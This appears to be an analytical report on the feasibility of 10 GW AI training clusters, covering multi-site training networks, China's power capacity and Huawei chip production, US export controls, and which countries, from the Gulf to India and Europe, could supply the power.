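The network would cost about $410 million, of which $290 million is for buying and burying the fiber and $120 million is for switches. Epoch AI estimates that the buildings would cost $90 billion and the racks more than $150 billion, so the network would add less than 0.2% to their combined cost.

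### What the design assumes and leaves out

The result depends most on the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size, adding data to a round does little more to improve the model. Epoch AI's figure of 1.1 billion tokens extends a published trend far past the batches in known training runs. The largest batch used for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, was 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, each round would last 0.27 seconds, and the same exchange would make training about 80% longer. More bandwidth would shorten the exchange, but the fiber delay alone would still add 9% to the training time.

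The power supply is a weaker part of the design. Epoch AI calculated each plant's unused capacity from its output over a whole year. The plant with the most unused capacity, Rock Springs in Maryland, produced only 2% of what it could have in 2024, because it runs only when local demand peaks. Other customers need its power at those times, so the data centers would have to use less, or someone would have to build more capacity. Epoch AI treats the plants as a guide to where power might exist and doubts that these particular ones could spare so much.

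Epoch AI also left out the amplifiers that strengthen signals along the fiber, which it expected to cost less than $5 million. Its cost list has no separate item for the optical transceivers that send and receive the signals. The ring would need about 345,000 transceivers at 800 gigabits per second each. At an assumed $5,000 apiece, they would cost $1.7 billion, which is four times the published network cost but under 1% of the cost of the buildings and racks. The estimate also excludes spare fiber routes, grid upgrades and extra staff. Cost is unlikely to decide whether a cluster is spread out, but permits for thousands of kilometers of fiber through many states could take years.

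### What companies have done

Companies have trained models across multiple buildings and sites, but at a much smaller scale. Epoch AI reports that Google used the same basic method to divide the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data center buildings. Epoch AI's central estimate is that this took 40 MW, or 1/250 of the power of a 10 GW run. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI's example model is over 200 times larger and would be trained across 23 sites, so the test supports the method but does not show that it works at 10 GW.

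Microsoft has gone furthest in planning for linked sites. It intends to connect large AI data centers in different regions, including its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, so that they can share training runs. Four sites of about 2.7 GW each, the size currently planned for Fairwater, would exceed 10 GW. Four large sites look more practical than 23 small ones because they need fewer permits, links and local workforces. Each would also stay below ERCOT's 3,200 MW limit, as long as a fault did not also disconnect neighboring loads. Epoch AI likewise expects clusters above 10 GW to combine sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

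### Which jobs need one site

The need for a single site depends on how often the chips must exchange data, and how much:

| Job | What must travel between sites | One site needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting individual calculations among chips | Intermediate results, many times in each round | Yes |
| Training one model on shared batches of data | A full set of gradients every few seconds | No, with dedicated fiber |
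| Reinforcement learning and synthetic data | Finished attempts and updated models | No |
| Separate experiments | Very little | No, if each fits on one site |
| Serving users | Requests and answers | No |

Large training runs use several of these methods together. In Epoch AI's design, chips within each site split individual calculations, and only the gradients cross long distances. An ordinary business internet connection would be too slow even for that, because it could carry the gradients for only about 560 million parameters per second.

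A company with 10 GW in total may not need to split its largest training run across sites, since it could spare roughly 3 GW for that run, which is not much more than Microsoft plans for Fairwater. A developer would need all 10 GW in one place only if a single run used all of it and the chips had to exchange far more data than long-distance fiber could carry.

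## Could China power and equip clusters of this size?

China could power several 10 GW clusters more easily than the United States could, but before about 2030 it would struggle to equip even one with its own chips. At its 2026 rate of production, Huawei, China's largest AI chip maker, would need about four and a half years to equip one. That cluster would do about 40% as much computing as a cluster of current Nvidia chips drawing the same power.

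### How much power China can count on

China had 3,890 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2025, according to National Energy Administration data in Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). It added 543 GW that year, including 311 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, according to Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity*. It added about 60 GW more in the first two months of 2026, bringing the total to 3,950 GW.

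Much of this capacity produces little when demand is highest. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22% of the year's electricity output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). The table converts nameplate capacity to firm capacity. The firm shares are rough assumptions. Solar's is set at 5% because demand can peak after dark.

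| Source | Capacity, end of 2025 | Added in 2025 | Assumed firm share | Firm capacity | Firm capacity added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, mostly coal | 1,500 GW | 85 GW | 85% | 1,275 GW | 72 GW |
| Hydro, nuclear and other | 550 GW | 28 GW | 70% | 385 GW | 20 GW |
| Wind | 640 GW | 119 GW | 10% | 64 GW | 12 GW |
| Solar | 1,200 GW | 311 GW | 5% | 60 GW | 16 GW |
| Total | 3,890 GW | 543 GW | | 1,784 GW | 120 GW |

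Only about a fifth of the new capacity counts as firm. Even so, China added about 120 GW of firm capacity in one year, while RAND expects the United States to gain a total of 82 GW by 2030. Coal plants provided more of China's new firm capacity than wind and solar combined.

Chinese demand is also growing quickly. If peak demand starts at about 1,500 GW, roughly its level in the summer of 2025, and rises by 5% a year, the country needs about 86 GW of new firm capacity annually, including a 15% reserve. That leaves 34 GW a year, enough for nearly three 10 GW clusters. There would be room for only one cluster a year if demand grew by 6%, and for four if it grew by 4%.

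The existing reserve margin is harder to estimate. On the table's assumptions, firm capacity exceeds the 1,500 GW peak by 19%. Keeping 15% in reserve would free about 59 GW, just enough for five clusters. But counting thermal plants at 80% of their capacity instead of 85% would remove 75 GW and leave a small deficit. A drought that cut hydropower would have a similar effect. The yearly additions are therefore a better reason for confidence than the margin.

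Construction of wind and solar may slow. Carbon Brief's *What does China's 15th 'five-year plan' for renewables mean for climate change?* reports that China's latest plan aims for 2,800 GW of wind and solar by 2030. That would require adding about 190 GW a year, less than half the 2025 rate. The yearly surplus would fall to about 19 GW, enough for one cluster but not two. China may exceed the target, since it met its previous one six years early. Storage will also help move solar power into the evening. REN21's *2026 China Case Study* (2026) puts pumped storage, which pumps water uphill and releases it through turbines later, at 66 GW in 2025 and on track for 120 GW by 2030.

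Five clusters would add about 3% to China's peak demand, compared with nearly 7% in the United States. China's experience with high-capacity direct-current lines would also help it supply a single site.

### Moving the data centers west

Much of China's wind, sunshine and coal is in the north and west, far from the large coastal cities. Under its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan, launched in 2022, the government encourages companies to put data centers near the power and send data over fiber. This works well for AI training, because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer, but less well for services that must respond within a few thousandths of a second.

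The plan covers computing of all kinds. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the plan aimed to raise national capacity to 300 exaFLOPS (300 billion billion operations a second) by 2025. China had 633 large data centers in 2023, but most data centers from that period lack the power density and cooling that AI chips need.

Inner Mongolia has become a center for the newer kind. In August 2026 the energy company Envision opened a campus in the city of Ulanqab with a planned capacity of 2 GW, a fifth of a 10 GW cluster. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), a state media report, attributes the city's appeal to cheap land, cheap electricity and a cool climate. Envision calls the campus the world's largest single AI computing facility, but its planned capacity is a poor guide to what is running, since Epoch AI's wide search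 of Chinese sites found none close to a gigawatt.

### Inside Huawei's Horinger campus

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, provides the most detailed public evidence about a large Chinese AI site. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye applied Epoch AI's usual cooling-equipment method to satellite images and ruled out the north zone, where the roofs had too little cooling for dense AI hardware. That left four finished buildings with cooling for about 286 MW of IT power.

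Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, colored ghost images around the fans indicated that the blades had moved while the satellite was recording. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running, and they expected the fourth to start by December 2026.

Satellites cannot show which chips are inside Horinger, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and use. They estimate that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. They rate a 910C at 0.76 H100-equivalents and the whole site at about 81,000, or 7% of the computing at Colossus 2. Their 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 13% of Colossus 2.

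Horinger is one of the largest Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye found, with only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Their search was broad but not complete, so they could have missed another of that size.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the three running buildings at 170 MW and projects 216 MW when the fourth opens. These figures are lower than the cooling capacity because only about 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly in use. A larger building of 135 MW should bring the campus to 351 MW in early 2028. An unconfirmed second phase could raise the total to 50 buildings. If all 50 were as large as that one, the campus would have 6.8 GW of IT power, less than the 8.3 GW in a 10 GW cluster.

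### A 10 GW cluster with Huawei chips

Horinger's running buildings provide about 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Colossus 2 provides about 1,175, based on the 1.112 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The comparison below applies both rates to 8.3 GW of IT power. Its production estimates for 2026 also come from Epoch AI.

| | Huawei chips, as at Horinger | Nvidia chips, as at Colossus 2 |
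|---|---|---|
| Computing in a 10 GW cluster | 4.0 million H100-equivalents | 9.8 million |
| Maker's output in 2026 | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| Output needed to fill the cluster | 4.5 years | 5 months |
| Facility power needed for 9.8 million H100-equivalents | 25 GW | 10 GW |

Matching the Nvidia cluster would take 11 years of Huawei's present output, leaving no chips for other customers. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has already put off overseas sales for lack of chips. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of domestic AI chip output at about 80%, so adding the output of all other Chinese firms, such as Cambricon, would shorten the 4.5 years to about 3.6.

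Newer Huawei chips do not necessarily improve these figures. The next building at Horinger should hold about 76,000 Ascend 950DT chips, which Epoch AI expects to add 37,000 H100-equivalents on 135 MW. At that rate, a 10 GW cluster would have only 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The figure is low partly because Huawei made the processor smaller, probably to get more working chips from each silicon wafer. H100-equivalents also measure only arithmetic speed, so they don't reflect the 950DT's faster memory compared with the 910C, which helps when a model is answering users.

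Nvidia's chips are improving as well. The company claims that its new Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the Blackwell chips in Colossus 2. Chipmakers usually base such claims on a favorable task, but a much smaller gain would still widen the gap.

### Why Huawei makes so few chips

Memory currently limits Huawei's output. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips that year: about 240,000 with Chinese HBM, 750,000 with slower memory, and 510,000 that depend on stockpiled or smuggled parts. Epoch AI acknowledges that its smuggling estimate is speculative. The estimate rests partly on unusual jumps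 in two distributors' revenue.

Processors are a separate problem. US controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. As a result, Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expects that disadvantage to last until at least 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of circuitry, but its first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first.

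Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. At that rate, equipping a 10 GW cluster like the one in the table would still take four years. But in an optimistic case, China's capacity for making HBM grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would fill three or four such clusters at Horinger's computing per watt, or fewer if better chips did more computing per watt. SMIC would also have to make enough processors to go with the memory.

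The Chinese government aims to have 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing nationwide by 2030, and Hart (2026) reports $532 billion of planned investment over five years (*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). If the target counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese totals usually do, it equals about 9.9 million H100s. One 10 GW cluster with the chips used at Colossus 2 would provide nearly the same amount.

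### US controls on chips and on remote access

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls and has tightened and loosened them since.

Under a January rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS considers applications to sell certain chips to China case by case, where it previously expected to refuse them. Sellers must have an independent laboratory test each shipment, and buyers must screen out unauthorized remote users. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* names Nvidia's H200 among the eligible chips and lists a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume. The H200 performs about as many operations a second as the H100 but has more memory.

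Large H200 sales would add more to China's computing than Huawei can soon. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. They would provide three-quarters as much computing as the Huawei cluster in the table, using less than half the power. It isn't clear that Chinese companies would buy that many. Hart reports that Chinese buyers have avoided US chips even where licenses exist, while Epoch AI finds that Chinese AI labs still choose Nvidia when they can.

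Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips outside China, either through foreign subsidiaries or by renting computing from data centers in other countries. The subsidiaries have needed a license since November 2023. BIS restated this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Quartz (2026) reports that the statement responded to concern that firms with operations in countries such as Malaysia had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses. Chinese companies could still rent computing, because someone else owned the chips.

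A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from renting remote computing in third countries to get around the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a license if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.

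The threshold is low, at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and around 760 of them reach the threshold. They would draw roughly 1 MW, or one ten-thousandth of the power of a 10 GW cluster. The threshold applies to linked data centers as a group, so a provider can't avoid the rule by splitting the work among several sites.

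Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-owned buyers. BIS is accepting comments until January 19 and could still change the details. How much computing Chinese companies lose will depend on how many licenses BIS grants.

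### Moonshot and DeepSeek

Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi AI models, illustrates the difficulty of doing without Nvidia. It usually takes about six months between major releases, but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If release times depended only on computing, a doubling would mean that Moonshot gets about half of its capacity from abroad. This estimate is rough because release times also depend on research and data.

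DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes much of the difficulty of working with Ascend to CANN, Huawei's software for running AI programs on the chips, which is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Despite this failure, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* concludes that developers can train on Chinese chips at extra cost when they can't get Western ones.

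DeepSeek is reportedly planning a much larger investment in Ascend. Gerke, in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, describes a gigawatt-scale cluster, and Hart puts the plan at 160,000 of the chips in Inner Mongolia. These figures do not match, because at the power density expected for the next Horinger building, 160,000 chips would use only about 285 MW of IT power. They would provide around 80,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as Horinger today. The order may be a first phase, or the gigawatt may be what the site could eventually draw. Even 160,000 chips would be half of the 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

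### Can cheap power make up for weaker chips?

Optimists argue that a country with plenty of electricity can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, write that China's power construction could help it narrow the gap with the United States. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, argues in the state-run Global Times that electricity may be one of the biggest deciding factors, and describes a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips already running in Zhengzhou. Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, argues that whole systems matter more than single chips, because Huawei can link many weak processors with fast optical networks.

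Huawei's newest design connects up to 8,192 chips, and one planned for late 2027 connects 15,488, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with any other at full speed, while in Huawei's larger systems, data for distant chips must pass through several shared links that can become congested. Epoch AI considers connecting chips into large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive, but Huawei has not published the network measurements that would show how well such a system trains a large model.

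At $70 per megawatt-hour, running 25 GW instead of 10 GW would cost about $9 billion more a year. The extra chips and buildings would cost far more. Epoch AI's estimates put both Horinger and Colossus 2 at about $38 million per megawatt of IT power, so the same amount of computing would cost about 2.5 times as much with Huawei's chips. For 9.8 million H100-equivalents, that is roughly $770 billion instead of $315 billion. Spread over five years, the difference is about $90 billion a year, or ten times the cost of the extra power. Even free electricity would offset only a small part of this difference, though building in China may be cheaper than Epoch AI assumes.

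The greater difficulty is that China cannot get the extra chips at any price. A cluster that uses 2.5 times as much power as an Nvidia cluster also needs more processors, and Huawei makes a quarter as many as Nvidia. CFR's analysts argue that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as many as Nvidia. Chip output will therefore probably determine how much computing China has over the next few years.

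Power could become more important later. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 forum post, expected China to remain well behind through 2027 but gave it a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030. By then China might have its own advanced chip-making machines, while US developers ran short of power. China's advantage in electricity will matter much less if the United States solves its power problem or if China's machines arrive late.

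Several observations in 2027 and 2028 would help to settle the question:

- **Huawei's production after the stockpile runs out.** If it keeps rising without foreign memory, Epoch AI has underestimated Chinese HBM. A fall would confirm that memory is the limit.
- **Finished buildings that stand idle.** Halls with power and cooling but no sign of use would point to a shortage of chips. The 76% rack occupancy around Horinger is a hint of this, although new data centers often take months to fill.
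- **A leading model trained entirely on Ascend chips.** The number of chips and days it took would show how much performance Huawei loses to its software and networks.
- **Moonshot's release dates after February 2027.** Longer gaps would suggest that Chinese chips cannot yet replace rented Nvidia ones, provided that BIS has in fact refused licenses.

Satellite images can reveal buildings and cooling, but not who uses the chips or what they use them for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government can't know how China uses its computing unless sellers and data centers have to identify their customers.

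## Which other countries could host one?

One 10 GW cluster would need about 8% of Japan's electricity supply, 17% of France's or 30% of the United Kingdom's, based on figures Epoch AI published in November 2025. It would need about 2% of the supply in the United States and 1% in China. India and the European Union as a whole could probably host several by the early 2030s. France, Saudi Arabia and Japan might each host one. The UK and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) probably could not host one, although the UAE is already building a 1 GW cluster.

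Epoch AI based its percentages on each country's average power output in 2024. Hosting a cluster looks harder when judged against peak demand. A country with little spare capacity at its peak would have to build most of the 11.5 GW that one cluster requires, including reserve, while also replacing old plants and meeting other growth in demand.

| | Recent peak demand | Share equal to one 10 GW cluster |
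|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | About 47 GW | 21% |
| Saudi Arabia | 77 GW | 13% |
| France | About 85 GW | 12% |
| Japan | About 165 GW | 6% |
| India | About 250 GW | 4% |
| European Union | A little over 400 GW | About 2% |

The Saudi figure is the 2025 record reported by MEES, an energy publication, and the others are approximate. Smaller sites are much easier to fit, and Epoch AI expects that countries such as France and Japan could still build a few sites of around 1 GW.

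### Abu Dhabi's 5 GW campus

The largest plan in the Gulf was unveiled in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, with the US and UAE presidents attending. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5 GW campus with a first phase of 1 GW. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The first phase, Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion, and G42's partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

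Very little of the 5 GW UAE-US AI campus is ready. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that builders have finished two buildings for the first 200 MW, which are now entering commissioning, the testing stage before normal use. The other 800 MW of Stargate UAE is not ready yet, and the remaining 4 GW of the campus is only planned.

The full campus could use as much power as a quarter of current UAE demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). A 10 GW cluster would use the equivalent of about half. Abu Dhabi has 25 GW of installed capacity and is projected to have 50 GW by 2050, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi’s power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion* (2026). Growth may come sooner, as Ewec, the state company that buys Abu Dhabi's electricity, forecasts a 70% rise in demand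 between 2026 and 2033, according to MEED's *Abu Dhabi expects 45% emissions cut as electricity demand rises* (2026). If capacity grew at the same rate, Abu Dhabi would add about 17 GW by 2033, and one cluster with its reserve would take two-thirds of that.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle for Abu Dhabi, which has set aside almost $82 billion for its power grid over the next decade (Warner, *Tested by war, Abu Dhabi charts its energy and water future*, 2026). In November, investors completed the financing of Taweelah C, a 2.6 GW gas plant priced at $2.1 billion (Enerdata, *2.6 GW Taweelah C gas-fired power project (UAE) reaches financial close*, 2026). At that price, five such plants would provide 13 GW for about $10.5 billion, although new orders would probably cost more at today's turbine prices. The state energy company Masdar is also building a $6 billion project to supply 1 GW of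 renewable power around the clock.

Forecasters do not expect the UAE to build on that scale soon. Power Technology reports a forecast that the country's gas-fired capacity will grow from 44.4 GW in 2025 to nearly 46 GW in 2035. That increase is smaller than Taweelah C, so the forecast must assume that some plants will close. In March 2026 Wood Mackenzie expected all UAE data centers together to use just over 6 TWh in 2030, according to Energetica India's *UAE Electricity Consumption to Exceed 6 TWh by 2030* (2026). That is an average of 0.7 GW, less than Stargate UAE would use at full power. Argus Media reported that the UAE's energy minister has called the growth in demand "overwhelming".

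### Saudi Arabia's plans

Saudi Arabia has a larger grid. Its average load, calculated from MEES's sales figures, is about 40 GW, roughly half the summer peak, so a cluster that could disconnect from the grid on the hottest afternoons could run on spare power for most of the year. Otherwise, the cluster and its reserve would need the output of five new plants the size of the 2.3 GW gas plant for which the kingdom recently signed a contract.

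Saudi Arabia's data center projects are much smaller than its grid could support. Humain, an AI company owned by the country's sovereign wealth fund, and the developer DataVolt have started building 100 MW at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, which should be ready in 2028. They plan to expand the campus to 1.5 GW and use some renewable energy. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that in February 2025 the plan was to have 1.5 GW running by 2028, fifteen times what the companies are now building for that year.

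Humain's other recent projects are of similar size. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) describes a $1 billion construction contract with an option to double the site's capacity. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of the expansion is for an unnamed US customer. Humain is also planning a 6 GW campus, and MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reports that the company has brought in a contractor at an early stage.

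### Dependence on US chip licenses

No Gulf country can fill these sites without US permission, because exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips there. In return for access to the chips, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 and Humain. At about 2.7 kilowatts of facility power per chip, the rate for GB200 racks, each company's full allowance would use about 95 MW.

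Larger chip deals would still leave the Gulf far short of hosting several 10 GW clusters. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* mentions up to 600,000 Nvidia chips for Humain, which would draw about 1.6 GW. It puts the combined target of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE at 8–10 GW. If all three countries completed every announced project, their combined capacity would be about enough for one 10 GW cluster.

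### What the Iran war changed

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host US forces. In March the Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, all ordinary cloud sites rather than AI clusters. On July 21 Iran struck an Amazon site in Bahrain for a second time, saying the company provided cloud services to US military intelligence. By August the two sides had attacked at least five data centers in the region, including one in Iran, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026).

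Stargate UAE could be attacked next. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named it as a potential target and showed its supposed location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has itself been attacked.

The UAE is reconsidering whether to put 5 GW in one place. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites four people who expect a network of data centers across the country instead. The first phase would continue near the air base, with more protection. Officials are considering air defenses, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was going as planned, and Reuters could not tell how close the government was to a decision.

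Splitting the campus into separate sites would barely slow training, but each site would need its own power connection and air defenses. Insurance is also becoming expensive or impossible to get. An insurer told Goldman that data centers are essentially giant warehouses, and that little can be done to harden them against bombs and drones.

The war also mostly stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which disrupted about 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG). Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). US prices stayed stable because American export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers could not bid for more US gas. Abu Dhabi's power supply also held up. An official at its energy department told The National in August that the conflict had damaged none of its power assets.

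Epoch AI expected existing data centers in Europe and Asia to keep running, but thought a 10–20% rise in total costs could stop some planned ones. At the costs used earlier for a 1 GW site, electricity prices would have to reach 2.4 to 3.8 times their starting level to raise total costs that much. A 70% rise in electricity prices would add only about 5%. A longer closure of the Strait of Hormuz would be more serious. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies that a year-long closure could raise Europe's gas price to nearly four times its prewar level.

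Epoch AI considered the effect on investment the most important. Gulf investors had reportedly committed up to $300 billion to AI, and lower oil revenue or greater caution could reduce that. But they spend tens of billions of dollars a year, while total AI investment may soon exceed $1 trillion. Epoch AI also doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than 10% of the world's AI data centers. The region produces about 2% of world GDP, and energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States.

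Epoch AI wrote its tentative analysis in April, before the second Bahrain strike, but events since then mostly support it. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) argued in May that commentators were wrong to declare the Gulf's AI ambitions over. Builders have since finished the first buildings in Abu Dhabi and broken ground at Oxagon. The war has not stopped construction, but it has made a single 10 GW site in the Gulf much less likely.

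### France and the rest of the European Union

France has the best case in Europe for hosting a cluster because it already generates more electricity than it uses. Its net exports in 2024 were 89 TWh, slightly more than the 87.6 TWh that a 10 GW cluster would use at full power all year. Most of its electricity comes from nuclear plants, so the rise in gas prices affects France less than its neighbors.

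France's surplus shrinks on cold evenings, when demand rises sharply because many homes have electric heating. At those times, a cluster would have to use less power, or France would have to build new plants or import electricity. On other days, the countries that now buy French electricity would have to replace what the cluster used.

French plans are far below 10 GW. Latitude Media's *AI infrastructure investment is going global* describes a plan for France and the UAE to invest €30–50 billion in a 1 GW data center powered by nuclear plants. A group that includes the UAE fund MGX and the French AI company Mistral later chose Fouju, near Paris, for a campus of up to 1.4 GW. The group aimed to start building in the second half of 2026 and open the first part in 2028. In Portugal, the developer Start Campus has secured power for a 1.2 GW site.

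The EU has a large enough grid for several clusters, and it has planned far more data centers than it will probably build. Euronews' *EU data centres* (2026) discusses a tripling of capacity and finds that climate and labor laws lag behind. Euronews' *Could Europe's AI boom drive up your energy bills?* (2026) reports that the boom could add as much electricity demand as Spain. Spain uses roughly 250 TWh a year, nearly as much as three 10 GW clusters would.

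An analysis of thousands of projects gives a much higher figure. Europe's data centers could use ten times as much electricity as now if developers carry out all their plans, according to *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026). They currently use about 70 TWh a year, so the increase would be about 630 TWh, enough for seven clusters. Uptime Institute expects a quarter of large projects worldwide to materialize. If only a quarter of Europe's increase materialized, it would be enough for fewer than two clusters.

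Europe also lacks customers for sites this large. The EU plans to subsidize "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, but it would take around 37 of them to match a 10 GW cluster of GB200s. The research group interface argues that even these gigafactories may not attract enough demand. Such sites usually depend on a frontier developer as their main customer, and Europe has very few such developers.

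### The United Kingdom

Britain could not add a 10 GW cluster without rebuilding much of its power system. For the winter of 2025–26, the grid operator expected supply to exceed peak demand by about 6 GW, which the grid needed as a reserve for breakdowns and cold weather. One cluster with its reserve would take more than three plants the size of Hinkley Point C, the 3.2 GW nuclear plant under construction in Somerset. That plant will not open before 2030.

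Britain's largest public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 MW. In September 2025 Microsoft and the cloud company Nscale announced a site at Loughton, near London, with 50 MW of power, expandable to 90 MW. In 2025 the government planned for at least 6 GW of AI data centers nationwide by 2030. Six gigawatts is less than one 10 GW cluster would need, and the sites would depend mainly on a grid where gas often sets the price of electricity.

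### India

India is the strongest candidate outside the United States and China. Its peak demand reached about 250 GW in May 2024, and government planners have projected about 366 GW for 2031–32. That projection implies growth of around 15 GW a year, which is more than a 10 GW cluster would add. India also has long-distance direct-current lines that could bring power to one area.

India's difficulty is supplying power at all hours, because much of its new capacity is solar and its shortages tend to come in the evening. Planners also want at least 80 GW of new coal capacity by 2032, but most is meant for homes and industry. Two or three clusters seem feasible if their owners pay for batteries or new plants, but five would require India to raise its construction targets.

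Reliance Industries began work in 2025 on a campus at Jamnagar, in the Indian state of Gujarat, which it plans to expand to gigawatt scale using its own solar power and batteries. In February 2026 it expected the first 120 MW to start running in the second half of the year. Google has announced a campus of about 1 GW at Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. Both planned campuses would have to be roughly ten times larger to reach 10 GW.

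### Japan and Malaysia

A single cluster in Japan could not draw freely on the whole country's electricity supply, because the east runs at 50 hertz and the west at 60, and the converters between them can carry only a few gigawatts. A 10 GW cluster near Tokyo would therefore depend mostly on eastern plants. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, supplies that region, but it would produce only 8.2 GW even with all seven reactors running. Japan also gets 30–40% of its electricity from gas, nearly all of it imported as LNG, which leaves it exposed to another closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Dividing a cluster between east and west would be more realistic.

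Malaysia has attracted large AI sites, including DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, which Epoch AI's database of AI data centers lists at 473 MW. But its grid does not have room for a 10 GW cluster, which would equal about half of peninsular Malaysia's peak electricity demand.

### How many clusters each country could fit

The estimates below cover only power and assume that chips and money are available. They are judgments based on the size and growth of each grid.

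| Country | 10 GW clusters by the early 2030s | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| China | Several | Yearly additions of firm capacity have recently exceeded demand growth by enough for nearly three |
| United States | Several, with faster grid connections or flexible loads | Large grid, but other customers will need most of the expected new capacity |
| India | Several | One would add less than a normal year's growth in peak demand |
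| European Union | Several, in different countries | Large combined grid, but limited room in most member states |
| France | One | Exports about as much electricity as a cluster would use, but has little to spare on cold evenings |
| Saudi Arabia | One | Large grid with spare power outside summer; would need about five new gas plants to run at full power all year |
| Japan | One, divided between regions | Separate eastern and western grids, and heavy dependence on imported gas |
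| UAE | None | One would use about half as much power as the whole country does now |
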